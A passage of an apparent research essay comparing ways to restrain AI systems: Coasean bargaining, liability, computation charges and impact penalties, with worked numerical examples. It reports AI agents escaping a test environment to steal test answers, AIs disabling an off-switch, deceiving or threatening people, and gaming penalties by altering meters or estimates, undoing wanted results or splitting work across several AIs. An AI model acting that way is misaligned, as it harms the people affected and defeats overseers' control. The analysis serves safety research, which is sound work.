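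With private information, the outcome also depends on who holds the right. If the neighbour can forbid the computation, it goes ahead only when v exceeds c by at least 1/4, which happens 28% of the time. If the operator has the right to compute, the neighbour has to pay it to stop. They agree to stop only when c exceeds v by at least 1/4, so the computation goes ahead 72% of the time. Ideally, it would go ahead 50% of the time. In *Status Quo Bias in Bargaining*, McKelvey and Page (2000) found a similar bias towards whatever happens without a deal. This bias is a reason to give the right to the people at risk if wrongly running a computation would be much worse than wrongly stopping one.

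*Pollution Claim Settlements under Correlated Information* (Pesendorfer, 1998) describes earlier results about a polluting plant whose neighbours each have a veto and a private estimate of their own harm. If the harms are unrelated, the chance of an efficient outcome falls to zero as the number of neighbours grows, because the plant has to pay every neighbour enough to remove the temptation to exaggerate.

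Pesendorfer shows that correlation between the harms can solve this. In the simplest version, each neighbour suffers either a fixed harm or none, and a mediator pays compensation only if every neighbour reports harm. Unharmed neighbours think it very unlikely that all the others were harmed, so they have little to gain by lying. People's fears about AI are probably correlated, since they depend on much of the same evidence. But a harmed neighbour would usually get nothing and very occasionally get an enormous sum, which few people would regard as compensation.

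### When one side is far more capable

A powerful AI that bargained for its operator might predict the neighbour's limit precisely. It could then offer a dollar more than c and refuse to negotiate. The neighbour would accept, and the computation would go ahead almost exactly when it should, capturing nearly all of the possible gain instead of 27/32. The operator would keep almost all of that gain, and the neighbour would get at most a dollar, compared with about $70,000 on average under sealed prices.

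That outcome is efficient only if the neighbour understands the harm. Suppose the computation is worth $200,000 and would do $400,000 of harm, but the AI persuades the neighbour that the harm would be $100,000. The neighbour sells permission for slightly more than $100,000, and the neighbour and the operator together end up $200,000 worse off.

The AI could also threaten to do harm so that people would pay it to stop. Coase noticed that a rancher might enlarge the herd for this reason, but he saw this as a step in the bargaining that would not affect the final number of cattle. In the chip-hour example, the company might threaten to use 1,000 chip-hours instead of 800. Carrying out the threat would cost the company $200 and do another $600 of harm, so a neighbour who believed the threat would pay up to $1,500, instead of $900, to reduce the company's use to 500 chip-hours.

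Coase is right that the company still uses 500 chip-hours. But the payment rewards the ability to do harm, so other people have a reason to build AIs that can make similar threats. An AI might also have to carry out a threat that somebody didn't believe. Coase's farmer was partly protected because a fence cost $9 a year, and the farmer would never pay the rancher more than that. If people have no affordable defence against an AI, it can demand everything they own.

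Bargaining also requires both sides to respect the right they are trading. If permission costs $1,500 and an AI can get around the neighbour's objections for $100, it has no reason to buy permission. A contract offers little protection against someone no court can reach. Deryugina and colleagues report that Finland, supported by Norway and Sweden, spent a decade trying to get Russian smelters to emit less sulphur, and failed partly because contracts were hard to write and enforce in Russia. An AI strong enough to ignore the courts would be a worse partner, because it might also be able to take back whatever it had paid.

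### Could AI agents do the bargaining?

AI could also remove some of the obstacles. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Seb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, imagines that everyone has an AI agent that knows their preferences and negotiates for them. In one example, the agent of a family whose child has asthma asks a high price for letting diesel trucks use their street. A delivery company's agent instantly compares that price with the cost of another route. In an emergency, the neighbours' agents could waive the fee.

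Krier expects work that now costs $10,000 in legal fees to cost pennies. If arranging the deal with the 9,000 people in the earlier example cost a tenth of a cent each instead of a dollar, the total would fall from $9,000 to $9, well below the $450 gain. The agents could also form a coalition almost immediately, which would help people who each lose too little to organise themselves.

To deal with hold-outs, Krier suggests bargaining clubs. Each member privately enters the lowest price they would accept, software combines the entries into a single offer, and everyone gets the same price if the deal succeeds. Krier thinks members do best by being honest, because asking for more might make the deal fail. But Myerson and Satterthwaite's buyer and seller also risk losing the deal, and they still bluff. A common price can also force the club to ask for more than the total harm. If 99 of the 100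 neighbours would accept $15 and one honestly needs $40, the club has to ask for $4,000, although the total harm is only $1,525.

Krier's other safeguards include reducing the votes of people who keep making extreme demands, or charging them a regular fee based on the price they name. These might work, but they weaken the individual veto. They avoid the impossibility results partly by making the bargain less voluntary, much as the Santa Maria council's tax did.

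Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues are more cautious in *The Coasean Singularity?*. They agree that agents could easily find prices, negotiate, write contracts and monitor whether people keep to them. Computation limits an agent more than time does, so an agent can conduct many negotiations at once and continue them for months. But such easy negotiation can overwhelm the other side, as when AI lets applicants flood employers with customised applications. Agents could likewise flood an AI operator with compensation claims. One person could also pose as thousands of victims, so the operator would have to verify which were real.

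Agents that use more computation may bargain better, which would favour rich users and increase the computation that people were bargaining about. Krier replies that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's, and that governments could give poorer people vouchers for agents. This reply is plausible for everyday disputes but less convincing when the other side is an AI company that keeps its best model for itself.

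A small version of this market already exists. AI agents that read websites impose costs on the sites' owners, and the internet company Cloudflare now lets owners charge agents for each visit. Shahidi and colleagues compare this to a Pigouvian tax, but it is also a Coasean bargain, because the people affected set the price and the agent can accept it or leave. The bargain works because each visit has an identifiable victim, the site's owner, who can block an agent that doesn't pay. An oracle's dangerous answers don't have identifiable victims, and the people affected can't block the oracle if it doesn't pay.

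Krier accepts that bargaining won't stop someone who wants to release a pathogen, and so leaves catastrophic risks to the state, along with enforcing contracts. Powerful people also can't reliably promise not to use their power later, but Krier hopes that public records and automated audits would discourage them from breaking their word. Shahidi and colleagues explicitly exclude superintelligent AI from their analysis. The case for bargaining is therefore stronger for electricity, noise and local pollution than for the harms that make people worry about a powerful oracle.

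### Paying after the harm

When people can't bargain in advance, a liability rule lets a court make the operator pay afterwards for the harm its AI does. An operator who expects this has a reason to be careful. The court assesses harm that has already happened, so it doesn't have to predict how likely the harm was, as a tax official would. Liability also gives the operator a reason to take any precaution that works, such as having the AI refuse to give out poison recipes, whereas a computation charge only gives it a reason to use less computation.

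The victim still has to identify the operator, which is sometimes easy. Pearson's *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents* describes an incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of another AI company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. OpenAI had both built and run the agents, so it would have been an obvious company to sue. But if victims can prove who was responsible in only one case out of five, operators will expect to pay for only a fifth of the harm they do, unless courts multiply the damages by five.

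The operator must also be able to pay. Liability deters people only up to the value of what a court can take from them, a limit Steven Shavell called the judgment-proof problem. As Pearson puts it, threatening a ten-year-old with a loss of $10 million may have no more effect than threatening a loss of $10,000.

Suppose a project has a one in a million chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is $10 million, so a $1 million precaution that removed the risk would be well worth taking. But if the operator has only $50 million, its expected liability is $50, and it won't spend $1 million to avoid that. Even an operator with $1 trillion would expect to pay only $1 million, a tenth of the expected harm. Either operator would pay only if the courts survived the catastrophe.

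An AI agent with no traceable owner may have no assets. Pearson explores whether such agents should have to hold money that a court could seize. This would work only if the agent had a lasting identity, valued money and couldn't hide its money. Pearson thinks most agents would care about money because they need to buy computation to keep running. But an agent that planned to break the law could avoid registering or pay a person to hold its accounts. Very high capital requirements might also push agents towards less regulated places, as they can with banks.

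The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed punitive damages for near misses, in which an AI does limited harm but could easily have caused a catastrophe. The operator would then pay for the risk of catastrophe while the operator and the courts still existed. In the example above, suppose a near miss is a thousand times as likely as the catastrophe, so the project has a one in a thousand chance of causing a near miss. If each near miss led to $10 billion in punitive damages, the operator would expect to pay $10 million, which equals the expected harm.

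An operator with $1 trillion could pay this, so it would take the $1 million precaution. The operator with $50 million would expect to lose only $50,000, a thousand times as much as before but still too little to make the precaution worthwhile. A law could require small operators to buy insurance, and insurers would have a reason to charge more for dangerous projects. This would bring back a price set in advance, but an insurer rather than a tax official would estimate the risk.

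Courts would face the same difficulty as the tax official, because they would have to decide how many near misses to expect for each catastrophe in order to set the damages. Operators would also have a strong reason to conceal near misses. The proposal depends on dangerous systems doing some smaller harm first, so courts would have nothing to punish if an AI behaved well until it was sure of success.

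## Would it be better to charge the AI for its impact?

A computation charge treats computation as a stand-in for harm, and the two often part company. An impact penalty charges the AI for changing the world instead. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, put most versions into one form:

score = R − λ × d(s, b).

R is the reward for the task, and s is the state of the world after the AI has acted. The designers compare s with a baseline state, b. The function d measures the distance between the two states, and λ is the charge per unit of distance.

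λ plays the part of a tax rate. If each unit of distance does harm worth two points on the AI's scale, Pigou's rule sets λ at 2. An internal charge, V − λc, is the special case in which d counts only the AI's own steps and the baseline is a world where it takes none. Everything else that the AI changes is free.

The rate can also have the same effect as a limit. Lindner and colleagues point out that λ can act as a Lagrange multiplier, the rate that leads to the same behaviour as a given constraint, just as the $3 tax matched a limit of 500 chip-hours. Designers who would rather fix the amount of disturbance than the rate could look for the λ that produces that amount, but the right λ changes whenever the task does.

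In 2012, a commenter on a forum post about low-impact AI suggested charging a paperclip-making AI for the negentropy it used up, which is roughly the world's capacity to do useful work. This falls between charging for computation and charging for impact. Another commenter objected that if the charge covered all the negentropy in the universe, the AI would have a reason to take over and stop everyone else from using any, while if it covered only a limited supply, the AI would have a reason to steal from elsewhere or get others to make the paperclips. A computation charge has the second problem. Impact penalties are meant to count everything that matters without giving the AI a reason to take over.

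### Comparing worlds with and without the AI

The post itself was by Armstrong (2012), in *The mathematics of reduced impact*, and it started from a simple intuition. If an AI has little impact, a world in which it never existed should look much like the world in which it does. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, developed this into a score of

U = u − μR,

where u is the value of achieving the goal, R now stands for the penalty, and μ is its rate. They put a maximum on u, as jacobt did in the step-penalty design.

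The AI needs a definite alternative to compare itself with. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest sending the signal that turns it on through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. Let X mean that the signal gets through and ¬X that it doesn't. Comparing the two worlds atom by atom would be useless, since they always differ. Designers would instead list millions or billions of varied measurements, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. If V is one possible set of readings, the penalty is

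R = the largest value of |P(V | X) − P(V | ¬X)| over all V.

An AI that made a few paperclips would barely change these probabilities, but one that took over the Earth would find it very hard to leave all the readings unchanged.

When there are many measurements, the largest difference in probability can be tiny even if the AI has a large impact. Suppose a million sets of readings are equally likely without the AI, and the AI replaces them with a million different ones, also equally likely. None of the original sets can now occur, but no single probability has changed by more than one in a million. Adding up the differences, which Armstrong considered in 2012, gives 2 in this case, the highest possible total.

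The impact penalty can't include the AI's own electricity use among its measurements, because that would immediately show whether the AI was on. It could include the whole county's use if the AI's share was too small to notice. A computation charge therefore covers almost exactly what the impact penalty has to leave out, so designers could use both without charging twice for the same thing.

Armstrong and Levinstein also considered defining low impact as being hard to detect. A 19th-century Londoner who left no trace probably had very little impact. The penalty would depend on how much of the future an ideal observer would have to examine to tell whether the AI had ever been on.

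### Keeping other options open

Nobody could calculate these penalties for a real AI, so later researchers looked for measures that a program could compute, at least in a very simple world. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, count the situations that the AI has put out of reach:

d(s, b) = (1/N) Σ max(r(b, y) − r(s, y), 0).

N is the number of possible states, and the sum runs over every state y. The term r(s, y) measures how easily the AI could get from s to y. In the simplest version, it is 1 if the AI can get there at all and 0 if it can't.

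Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed attainable utility preservation, which looks at goals instead of states. The designers give the AI a set of other goals, which can be random, and penalise each action a by

Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|,

where Qᵢ(s, a) is the best score the AI could expect on goal i after taking the action, and ∅ means doing nothing. They then divide by the AI's total ability to achieve these goals if it does nothing, and multiply by λ.

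This measure penalises gains in ability as well as losses. Turner's earlier post, *Towards a New Impact Measure* (2018), justifies this by treating gains in power as a kind of impact. Making one paperclip leaves nearly every other goal as achievable as before, but acquiring a powerful general-purpose tool makes almost all of them easier. Penalising gains is attractive for an oracle because breaking into a data centre would let it do far more of almost anything. It would therefore face a large penalty, even though a computation meter on its own machine would record nothing.

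A small example shows how the two measures differ. A room has two rows of three squares. The AI starts at the top left, earns 50 points for reaching the top right, and loses one point per step. A vase stands in the top middle square and breaks if the AI walks through it. The direct route takes two steps and the detour along the bottom row takes four, so with no other penalty the AI scores 48 by breaking the vase and 46 by going around it.

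The AI can be in any of the five squares without the vase while the vase is intact, and in any of the six once it is broken, which makes 11 possible states. All 11 are reachable at the start, because the AI can break the vase later, but only six are reachable once the vase is broken. Relative reachability therefore penalises the direct route by 5/11 and does not penalise the detour. Any λ above 4.4 makes the AI take the detour.

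For attainable utility, suppose that the AI's other goals are to stand directly below an intact vase and to stand in the bottom right corner. Let a goal that is n steps away be worth 0.9ⁿ, and let the penalty for each step be the average change compared with standing still. At the start, the two goals are worth 0.81 and 0.729. Walking into the vase reduces the first to zero and raises the second to 0.81, so the penalty is (0.81 + 0.081)/2, or about 0.45. Stepping down instead brings both goals one step closer and has a penalty of about 0.09. The totals for each route are:

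| | Through the vase | Around the vase |
|---|---|---|
| Score before any penalty | 48 | 46 |
| Relative reachability | 0.45 | 0 |
| Attainable utility | 0.49 | 0.38 |

With attainable utility, the AI goes around the vase only if λ is between about 17 and 122. Below that range it breaks the vase, and above it the AI never moves, because the penalty for even harmless walking exceeds the goal's value. The range depends on how the designers value distant goals. If each step of distance reduces a goal's value by 0.4%, as in Turner and colleagues' experiments, instead of 10%, the penalty for walking is much smaller and the range widens to between about 4 and 2,900.

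The future-tasks method turns the penalty into a bonus. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, reason that side effects matter because people may want the AI to do something else later in the same place. When the AI finishes, it earns

β Σ F(i) γ^nᵢ,

where F(i) is the chance that the next task is to reach state i, nᵢ is the number of steps this would take, γ is a discount for each step, and β is the importance of future tasks. If the 11 states in the room are equally likely to be the next task and there is no discount, the AI earns β with the vase intact and 6β/11 with it broken. It goes around if β is above 4.4, the same threshold as before.

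This bonus also gives the AI a reason to meddle. If somebody is about to eat a sandwich, all future tasks involving the sandwich will soon be impossible, so the AI could earn more by taking it away. Krakovna and colleagues therefore add an imaginary second AI that has done nothing since the start. The real AI earns the bonus for a task only when both have completed it, so nᵢ becomes the larger of their two step counts. Taking the sandwich then earns no extra bonus, because the idle AI let it be eaten and can't complete those tasks. Krakovna and colleagues prove that, in a world without chance events, doing nothing earns at least as much bonus as any other behaviour and the incentives match those of relative reachability.

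### Experiments from 2018 to 2020

The early tests used grids not much larger than the room with the vase. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' tests from 2018, the shortest route to the goal pushed a box into a corner, where nobody could get it out. The scores ran from 0 for the unsafe route to 1 for the safe one. An AI with no penalty scored 0. So did an AI penalised for making its baseline state hard to return to, because pushing the box in any direction earned the maximum penalty. AIs with relative reachability or attainable utility penalties scored close to 1.

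These scores are better than a designer could expect in practice, because the researchers tried eight rates between 0.1 and 300 for each penalty and reported the one that did best on a safety score that the AI couldn't see. A designer in the real world would have no such score, and trying a rate that is too low could cause the damage the penalty is meant to prevent.

In 2019, Turner and colleagues tested impact penalties on five grids, each designed to elicit a different mistake. Attainable utility preservation passed all five, relative reachability passed three, and an AI with no penalty passed two. One grid had a switch that would turn the AI off unless the AI disabled it. Relative reachability counts only lost options, so it did not discourage the AI from disabling the switch. Attainable utility preservation did, because it also counts gains, and an AI that stays on can achieve more of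 every goal. However, the version that passed every test had a perfect model of its world, and a version without one disabled the switch.

In a test similar to the one with the box, five random goals were enough to prevent the side effect. This suggests that damage tends to interfere with many goals at once, so designers don't need to guess which goals people care about.

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a larger test, SafeLife, based on Conway's Game of Life, in which the cells of a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. The AI earns points for building or removing certain patterns, but damaging the fragile green patterns nearby doesn't affect its score. The researchers measured side effects by comparing the final green patterns with those that would have existed if the AI had done nothing. AIs trained without a penalty became more efficient with practice,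 but their safety improved only at first.

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, then tried attainable utility preservation in SafeLife, using one extra goal that a small neural network had derived from random exploration. The table compares their results with those of the same learning method without a penalty.

| Task | Side effects | Reward |
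|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns, many green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while other cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove patterns | About 75% | Similar |

The reward sometimes rose, which is surprising because a penalty can't raise the reward of an AI that already acts perfectly. Turner and colleagues suspect that the penalty happened to guide the learning. When they raised the rate far enough, the AI stopped moving, like the AI in the room with the vase. The penalty also didn't prevent damage while the AI was learning.

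### Language models with overseers

For language-model agents, calculating which states are still reachable is hopeless. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replace that calculation with the opinions of several overseers, which can be smaller models or simple programs. Each overseer i gives every proposed action a score qᵢ, and the system chooses the action with the highest value of

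U(a) − λ Σ |qᵢ(a) − qᵢ(a₀)|,

where U(a) is the agent's own rating of the action and a₀ is a cautious default, such as doing nothing or asking a person. The overseers don't have to agree about what is good. An action becomes expensive when many of them rate it very differently from the default.

Nobody has to guess λ, because the system adjusts it after every action:

new λ = λ + η(ℓ − α).

Here ℓ is 1 if the action broke a rule and 0 if it didn't, α is the violation rate people will tolerate, and η sets the size of the adjustment. If α is 5% and η is 1, a violation raises λ by 0.95 and an acceptable action lowers it by 0.05, so 19 acceptable actions cancel out one violation. Baumol and Oates proposed setting pollution taxes in much the same way.

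Overman and Bayati prove that if a high enough λ makes the agent's behaviour safe, the long-run rate of violations will not exceed α, even in the worst possible sequence of situations. They tested the method on software repairs and text-based games. The violation rates came close to the targets in both, and weaker overseers restrained a stronger agent that the researchers had deliberately misaligned.

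This is an advance on choosing λ by trial and error, but it controls only an average. A 5% target makes sense for small mistakes that people can fix, but not for a catastrophe that can happen only once. Somebody also has to notice each violation soon enough to adjust the rate, but the harm from an oracle's answer may appear months later. If an action looks exactly like the default to every overseer, its penalty is zero however high λ is.

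### What should the designers compare the world with?

The world as it was when the AI started is the easiest baseline to observe, but it makes the AI responsible for everything that changes afterwards. In another of the 2018 tests, a conveyor belt carried a plate of sushi to a hungry customer. Relative reachability with this baseline led the AI to take the sushi off the belt, scoring 0, while an AI with no penalty usually left it alone and scored 0.8. In SafeLife, Wainwright and Eckersley found that an AI penalised for departures from the starting state would destroy the cells that generated new patterns to keep an empty area empty.

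Comparing the world with what would have happened if the AI had never acted solves the sushi problem, but it can give the AI a reason to undo its own work. In a third test, the AI earned points for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt before it fell off the end. The vase would have broken without the AI, so an intact vase counted as a deviation. The AI took the vase off the belt, collected its reward and then put the vase back so that it would break. By the same logic, an AI that had cured a patient might have a reason to make the patient ill again.

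Turner and colleagues solve this by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. After the rescue, doing nothing leaves the vase intact, so the AI has no reason to break it. But this baseline also removes good reasons to clean up. Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 paper describes an AI that opens the front door to go shopping, knowing that the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. The AI incurs the penalty for the vase when it opens the door. From then on, the vase will break if the AI does nothing, so closing the door doesn't reduce its penalty.

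Lindner and colleagues conclude that an AI should undo the side effects of its methods but not the results that people wanted, and that neither baseline separates the two. One suggestion is to keep rewarding the AI for as long as the task stays done, so that it would lose reward by smashing the rescued vase. They object that the AI would then have a reason to avoid being switched off.

Doing nothing can also be dangerous. An AI that stops steering a car on a winding road will crash it, so if impact is measured against doing nothing, the baseline is a crash. Krakovna and colleagues noticed that such an AI would face no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. Staying silent is an easier default for an oracle, although silence can have consequences too.

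### Which changes count, and at what rate?

Even with a good baseline, distance may be a poor measure of harm. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for every kilogram of waste. It may choose a process that releases a little poison over one that releases a lot of oxygen. Changing λ doesn't help, because the penalty depends on the wrong quantity. A proxy tax has the same weakness. The same penalty could also discourage the AI from removing carbon dioxide from the air, since that is also a change.

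Designers could give more weight to the changes people care about, but they would then have to specify those changes, and avoiding that was much of the appeal of a general measure of impact. *Be Considerate* (2021) points out a related limitation of the future-tasks bonus, which depends on the AI's own abilities. A tall robot that moved every plate to the highest shelf would lose none of the bonus, even if a child could no longer reach the plates. This is a serious gap because the measure is meant to protect other people.

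Armstrong and Levinstein doubt that designers could safely find the rate by starting with one so high that the AI does nothing and lowering it until the AI does something useful. A designer might lower the rate a million times with no effect, and the next reduction might take the AI straight from inaction to dangerous behaviour. There may be no safe rate, because news of anything the AI did could influence economic policy or the development of other AIs.

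Turner's post offers a way to choose the scale. The designers build a device that makes one paperclip with a tiny amount of energy, and use the impact of pressing its button as the unit. They can then limit the AI's total impact to a set number of these units, starting very low. This replaces an arbitrary number with something people can picture, but it still depends on having a good measure of impact. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review, found many remaining problems even in defining low impact.

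The AI might also tamper with the measurement. In Armstrong and Levinstein's design, it calculates the penalty from its own probability estimates, so it might lower the penalty by altering them, much as an AI charged for computation might alter its step counter. Several AIs could together have a large effect even if each stayed within a small budget.

### Butterfly effects

Every action changes the world a little, and chaotic systems such as the weather magnify small changes. In the 2012 discussion, Yudkowsky argued that this would make an impact penalty dangerous. Suppose an oracle prints "yes", the reader sneezes, and the sneeze eventually prevents a hurricane that would have hit Florida. An oracle penalized for changing the world's course might break out and destroy Florida in the way that most resembled a hurricane. More generally, a large penalty for any deviation might lead an AI to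 take control of everything to cancel out its own accidental effects.

Christiano, who had helped Armstrong with the proposal, replied that the AI can always choose to do nothing, so if the task is worth at most 1 point, the AI won't accept a penalty of more than 1 to complete it. Any sensible measure would give a global campaign to control the weather a much larger penalty.

Christiano also argued that a penalty based on probabilities would ignore most butterfly effects. Suppose a hurricane forms if an odd number of small events occur. The sneeze is one of them, and there are 1,000 others, each with an independent 1% chance. Whichever of the others occur, the sneeze changes whether the total is odd, and so whether the hurricane forms. But the chance of a hurricane is almost exactly 50% with or without the sneeze, differing by less than two in a billion. Armstrong and Levinstein make the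 same point with an AI that serves a voter apricots instead of biscuits and so swings a close election. If nobody could have predicted the result, serving the apricots counts as low impact.

This reply works less well as AIs get better at prediction. An AI that knew nearly all of the 1,000 other events could tell what the sneeze would do, and would have to count the hurricane as its own impact. Lindner and colleagues warned that very capable AIs might therefore do nothing, unless the rate was so low that it no longer prevented real damage. They suggested averaging over disturbances that the AI didn't cause, but knew of no working method for doing this. A computation charge avoids the problem because each step counts as one step, regardless of its effects.

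### A useful answer is a large impact

People ask an oracle important questions because they want the answers to change something, which makes it difficult to charge the oracle for its impact. A commenter called wedrifid illustrated this with a story about an oracle that is asked whether a certain computer program ever halts. The correct answer is "yes", and the oracle predicts that this answer will prove a theorem that helps physicists find a new source of energy. Answering would therefore have an enormous impact. Refusing to answer might have an even larger one, because it would reveal how much the question mattered.

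A penalty that covers the effects of answers penalizes the best answers most. A cure for cancer would change far more of Armstrong and Levinstein's measurements than a recipe for soup. A rate high enough to stop an oracle from publishing the design for a plague may also stop it from publishing one for a vaccine, unless the measure distinguishes good changes from bad ones.

Armstrong and Levinstein's simplest solution is to exempt the answer. If the AI stays off, a random generator produces a message instead, which has a tiny chance of being identical to the AI's. The penalty then compares worlds in which people received the same message O:

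R = the largest value of |P(V | X, O) − P(V | ¬X, O)| over all V.

The oracle would still be penalized for seizing a power station or hiding a copy of itself, but not for anything people did after reading its answer. Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge that the message itself can still be very dangerous. With this exemption, an impact penalty covers the harm done in finding an answer, which is also the harm that a computation charge handles best. The penalty covers this harm more completely than the charge does, because it includes stolen hardware and stolen information, but it no longer covers harm from answers such as poison recipes.

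A more careful version exempts the advice's success from the penalty, instead of the message. Suppose the oracle recommends one of 1,000 stocks, and a random pick replaces its choice if the oracle is off. If the chosen stock beats all the others, the oracle's owners announce that the advice was good. The penalty compares only worlds in which they make this announcement, which would happen one time in 1,000 without the AI. The oracle can make a lucky outcome much more likely, but the world that follows has to resemble one in which people got lucky. This works when people could have found the answer by chance, so it is little use for something like a 250,000-page proof.

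Two AIs might also share a task so that neither expects to have much impact. In Armstrong and Levinstein's example, people need to aim a laser at an asteroid heading for Earth. One AI supplies the horizontal coordinate and the other the vertical one, and each cares only about worlds where the other is switched off. The laser misses in those worlds, so each AI can give its correct number without expecting to change anything. Both are actually switched on, so the laser hits. The arrangement fails if either AI can see that the other is running.

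Christiano suggested putting the AI in a sealed box and penalizing it only for effects outside the box during the next hour. People would destroy everything in the box except the answer, which they would read only after the hour was up. Yudkowsky asked whether this was any different from an AI that cared about nothing beyond the hour and could give only a short answer. Christiano agreed that the proposal was mostly a formal way of telling the AI to stay in the box, and doubted that anyone could stop the AI from choosing a malicious answer.

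### Charging agents for the harm they do to each other

These penalties measure change as a proxy for harm. *Learning Optimal Pigovian Tax in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Hua, Gao and colleagues, 2023) describes an attempt to charge learning agents for the harm itself. Several agents play a game in which each one's selfish choices hurt the group. An additional agent acts as the tax authority and learns how much to add to or subtract from each player's reward to raise the group's total.

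One of the test games, Cleanup, has an orchard beside a polluted river. Players earn points by picking apples, but apples grow only if somebody cleans the river, and cleaning earns nothing. Suppose a player who stops to clean gives up two apples and enables the others to pick ten more. Under Pigou's rule, the cleaner would receive a subsidy worth ten apples, which makes cleaning worthwhile. The learned taxes led to higher total rewards than the earlier methods they were compared with, both in Cleanup and in a game where some players must operate a lever so that others can escape a room.

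The experiment shows that an AI can learn a useful set of taxes without an official who knows the harm in advance. But the tax authority could see every player's score, so it knew who had lost and by how much, and it could learn from its mistakes by playing again. Nobody would have these advantages with a powerful oracle, because no score would show whom a dangerous answer had harmed, and a catastrophe would leave no chance to try again.

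### The three restraints side by side

| | Computation charge | Hard budget | Impact penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Steps, tokens or chip-hours | Steps, tokens or chip-hours, up to a limit | The distance between the world and a baseline |
| What people must know to set it | The harm done by one more unit of computation and, for an internal charge, the real value of an answer | How much computation the AI can use before it becomes dangerous | A safe baseline, a distance that follows harm, a workable rate and how the AI's actions change the world |
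| What escapes | Computation on other machines, dangerous answers that take little work, and whatever people do with an answer | The same, along with any harm done below the limit | Harm that the distance ignores, harm that would have happened by default, and the answer's effects if designers exempt them |
| How an AI or a user can game it | Steal hardware or finished work, leave the computation to the customer, or alter the meter | Split the work into many questions, or use hardware that the limit doesn't cover | Undo the wanted result, spread the impact over several AIs, or alter the estimates behind the penalty |
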